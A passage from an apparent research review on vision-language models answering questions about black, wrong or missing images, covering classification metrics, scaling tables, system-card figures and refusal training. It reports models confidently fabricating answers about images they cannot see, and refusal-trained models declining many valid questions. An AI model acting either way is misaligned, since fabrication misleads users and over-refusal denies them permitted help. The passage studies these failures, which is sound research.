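1. They checked whether the black image registers at all. A set of fixed statements, such as "The image is completely black", should become more probable when the image is black. The score is the largest gain among these statements:

$$\text{LAD} = \max_{a}\big[S(a \mid \text{black image}) - S(a \mid \text{photograph})\big]$$

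Here $S(a)$ is the average log-probability per token of statement $a$. Pairs with a gain of 1.5 or less fall in the class "perceptual blindness". A gain of 1.5 is about a 4.5-fold rise in probability.

2. They measured how much the model's next-word probabilities differ between the two images, using KL divergence. If the difference is small, the model is largely ignoring the image, and the pair is a "language shortcut".
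3. For the remaining pairs, a separate language model read the answer to the black image. An answer that declines or says the image is black is a "robust refusal". Any other answer is "visual sycophancy", although no user put pressure on the model.

Overall, 5.6% of the pairs were classed as perceptual blindness, 18.6% as language shortcuts, 28.1% as visual sycophancy and 47.8% as robust refusals. Two annotators checked 25 answers in the visual sycophancy class and found that 20 gave no sign that the image was blank. Like the blur test described earlier, though, these results give little information about whether models ignore finer visual evidence.

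### Do fabricated answers rise with size?

The table gives Hong and Quan's results for three model families, in percent. The second column counts every fabricated answer about a black image, whatever its class.

| Model | All fabricated answers | Language shortcut | Visual sycophancy | Robust refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8 | 27.5 | 25.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4 | 4.7 | 40.1 | 55.2 |
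| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.8 | 21.2 | 34.3 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 76.4 | 34.7 | 48.0 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 98.0 |

Larger models fabricated answers more often in Llama-3.2-Vision but not in Qwen2.5-VL, although Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation do so more often. In Qwen2.5-VL, visual sycophancy rose by 14.6 points with model size, but the total rate of fabricated answers fell by 5.4 points, or about 2.4 standard errors.

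The total could fall because the language shortcut class also contains fabricated answers. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, visual sycophancy accounts for 25.5 of the 45.8 points, so about 20 points came from other classes, almost all from language shortcuts. For the 72-billion-parameter model, only 0.3 points came from other classes. The larger model's output depended more on the image, which moved its fabricated answers from the language shortcut class to visual sycophancy.

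The Qwen2.5-VL result also depends on the kind of blank image. When the image was random noise instead of black, fabricated answers fell from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 9.4% at 72 billion. For the smaller model, the choice of blank image therefore mattered more than size.

In the Llama-3.2-Vision family, the larger model did worse, but size wasn't the only difference. Hong and Quan ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B with weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory, while the smaller models ran at 16 bits. Nobody has tested whether the rounding changed how often these two models refuse.

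Some of the fabricated answers may also be harmless. Hong and Quan count answers as fabricated if they draw only on general expectations, even when they are reasonable. Answering "no" to "Is there a chair?" would be correct for a black image.

Earlier versions of Hong and Quan's paper reported a much stronger effect of scale. They classed a response as visual sycophancy if the model gave it a higher probability than a fixed refusal sentence. A model almost always gives its own response a higher probability than a sentence somebody else wrote, even when that response is a refusal, so the test was positive for 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs to which it applied. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the correction lowered visual sycophancy from 98.9% to 0.9%. Hong and Quan withdrew the claim that scale drives the figure towards 100%, so anyone citing an early version would report the opposite of the corrected result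 for the newest models.

Fabrication rates differ more between generations than between sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Qwen3-VL-8B fabricated answers to 4.7% of the questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B, nine times as large, did so for 40.4%. Hong and Quan suspect that Qwen3-VL's later training stages explain the drop, but other things also changed between the generations.

A model that refuses to answer about a black image can still invent objects in a real one. When Hong and Quan used an unrelated photograph, Qwen3-VL-32B reported objects that the question implied but the photograph didn't contain in 14.3% of cases, slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter version (12.2%). Qwen2.5-VL's rate fell with model size, from 15.1% to 9.7%.

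### A black image is not a missing one

Qwen3-VL's high refusal rate also disappears when there is no image at all. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine several views of a scene, recorded no refusals from Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,300 questions asked without the images. Gemma 4 31B refused all 300 questions about consistency between views and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 about counting. Refusal can therefore depend on the type of question, even within one model.

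The difference between black and missing images makes sense because a black image still produces visual tokens, so the model can describe what it shows. With no image, the only sign of a problem is that the question refers to an image the model never received.

The newest models have the same weakness with video. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, asked models for brief answers to 631 questions that couldn't be answered even with the original videos. Without the videos, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 5.2% of the questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused 15.8%. Qwen3-VL's refusal rate showed no trend with size. It was 6.2% at 2 billion parameters, 9.6% at 8 billion and 7.1% at 32 billion. A version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering refused 42.6%.

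Oddly, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the same questions when it had the videos. Without a video, it may have treated a short question as a request to guess. If so, a low refusal rate would partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which didn't say that a video should be there.

### OpenAI's missing-image test

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI included requests with important content removed in GPT-5's training, such as a question about an image that wasn't available. OpenAI rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

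When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported results from a version of CharXiv, a test about charts in scientific papers, with all the images removed. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. This is strong evidence that a new generation can largely overcome the problem, but OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the new training from the effects of other possible changes, such as a different model size.

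The improvement didn't last in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports their results separately for prompts that require a strict answer format, such as a single integer, and for more lenient prompts. GPT-5.1 failed about 34% of the time with either kind. GPT-5.2 failed 88.8% of the time with strict prompts and 54% with lenient ones. GPT-5's 9% may not be directly comparable with these figures, because OpenAI may have changed the prompts in between.

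OpenAI partly blames a conflict between following the format and declining to answer. That could explain the gap between GPT-5.2's two scores, but not why it failed 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1 on the lenient prompts. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the overall rate of deceptive answers in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, so a model can become more honest overall while getting worse at handling blank or missing images.

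### Training to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the way models learn. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average training loss than the best one that uses it, by only

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the question alone nearly settles the answer, the difference is close to zero and training gives the model little reason to look. Ordinary training data also contains no questions with a missing or wrong image, so nothing teaches the model what to do with one. More data of the same kind would not fix either problem.

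To fix this, they show the model each training question four times, once with the right image, once with a black image, once with a wrong image from the same field (such as another patient's X-ray) and once with a wrong image from a different field. The model is trained to decline to answer in the last three cases. To see which examples matter, they retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations of them. The first three result columns show the percentage of answers that treated the image as if it supported the question.

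| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds of image | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

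Ordinary training on answerable questions made the model worse, and training it to decline unanswerable questions about the right image didn't help. Training on black images eliminated the problem for black images but not for wrong ones. A model that refuses to answer whenever the image is black may have learned only to recognize black images, and this could also be true of Qwen3-VL.

Ahmed and colleagues also compared model sizes. Across all black and wrong images, the original Qwen2.5-VL treated the image as valid evidence in 45.0% of cases at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. Their full method, which also trains the connector to match questions with the right images, reduced this to an average of 9.4% at 7 billion parameters, compared with 10.5% at 32 billion and 10.1% at 72 billion. The tenfold increase in size removed less than half of the errors, whereas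 training removed almost four-fifths at the smallest size and left the larger models with no advantage.

The test images came from the same process as the training images, which probably favoured the trained models. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the rate still fell from 38.0% to 5.2%. The main drawback was that the 7-billion-parameter model declined 14.8% of valid questions on average, up from 2.6%, and one training run of another model produced a version that declined 44.3%.

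Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when models had a video but couldn't answer the question from it. The refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 23.4% as Qwen3-VL grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Refusal training raised this rate from 10.6% to 74.2% in the 8-billion-parameter model. But when the prompt let it answer, guess or decline, the trained model also declined 92% of the questions for which visible clues supported a reasonable guess. Training it to make such guesses reduced that to 31%.

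Training can also make fabrication worse. Hong and Quan used DPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its answer to the real photograph over its answer to the black image. Fabricated answers about black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They think the model memorized the preferred text. Another possible cause is their earlier classification error, because they used the same faulty rule to choose the training pairs. On their test questions, about 65% of this model's responses that the rule labelled as visual sycophancy were really refusals. If the training pairs were similar, most of them would have taught the model that refusing was the wrong answer.
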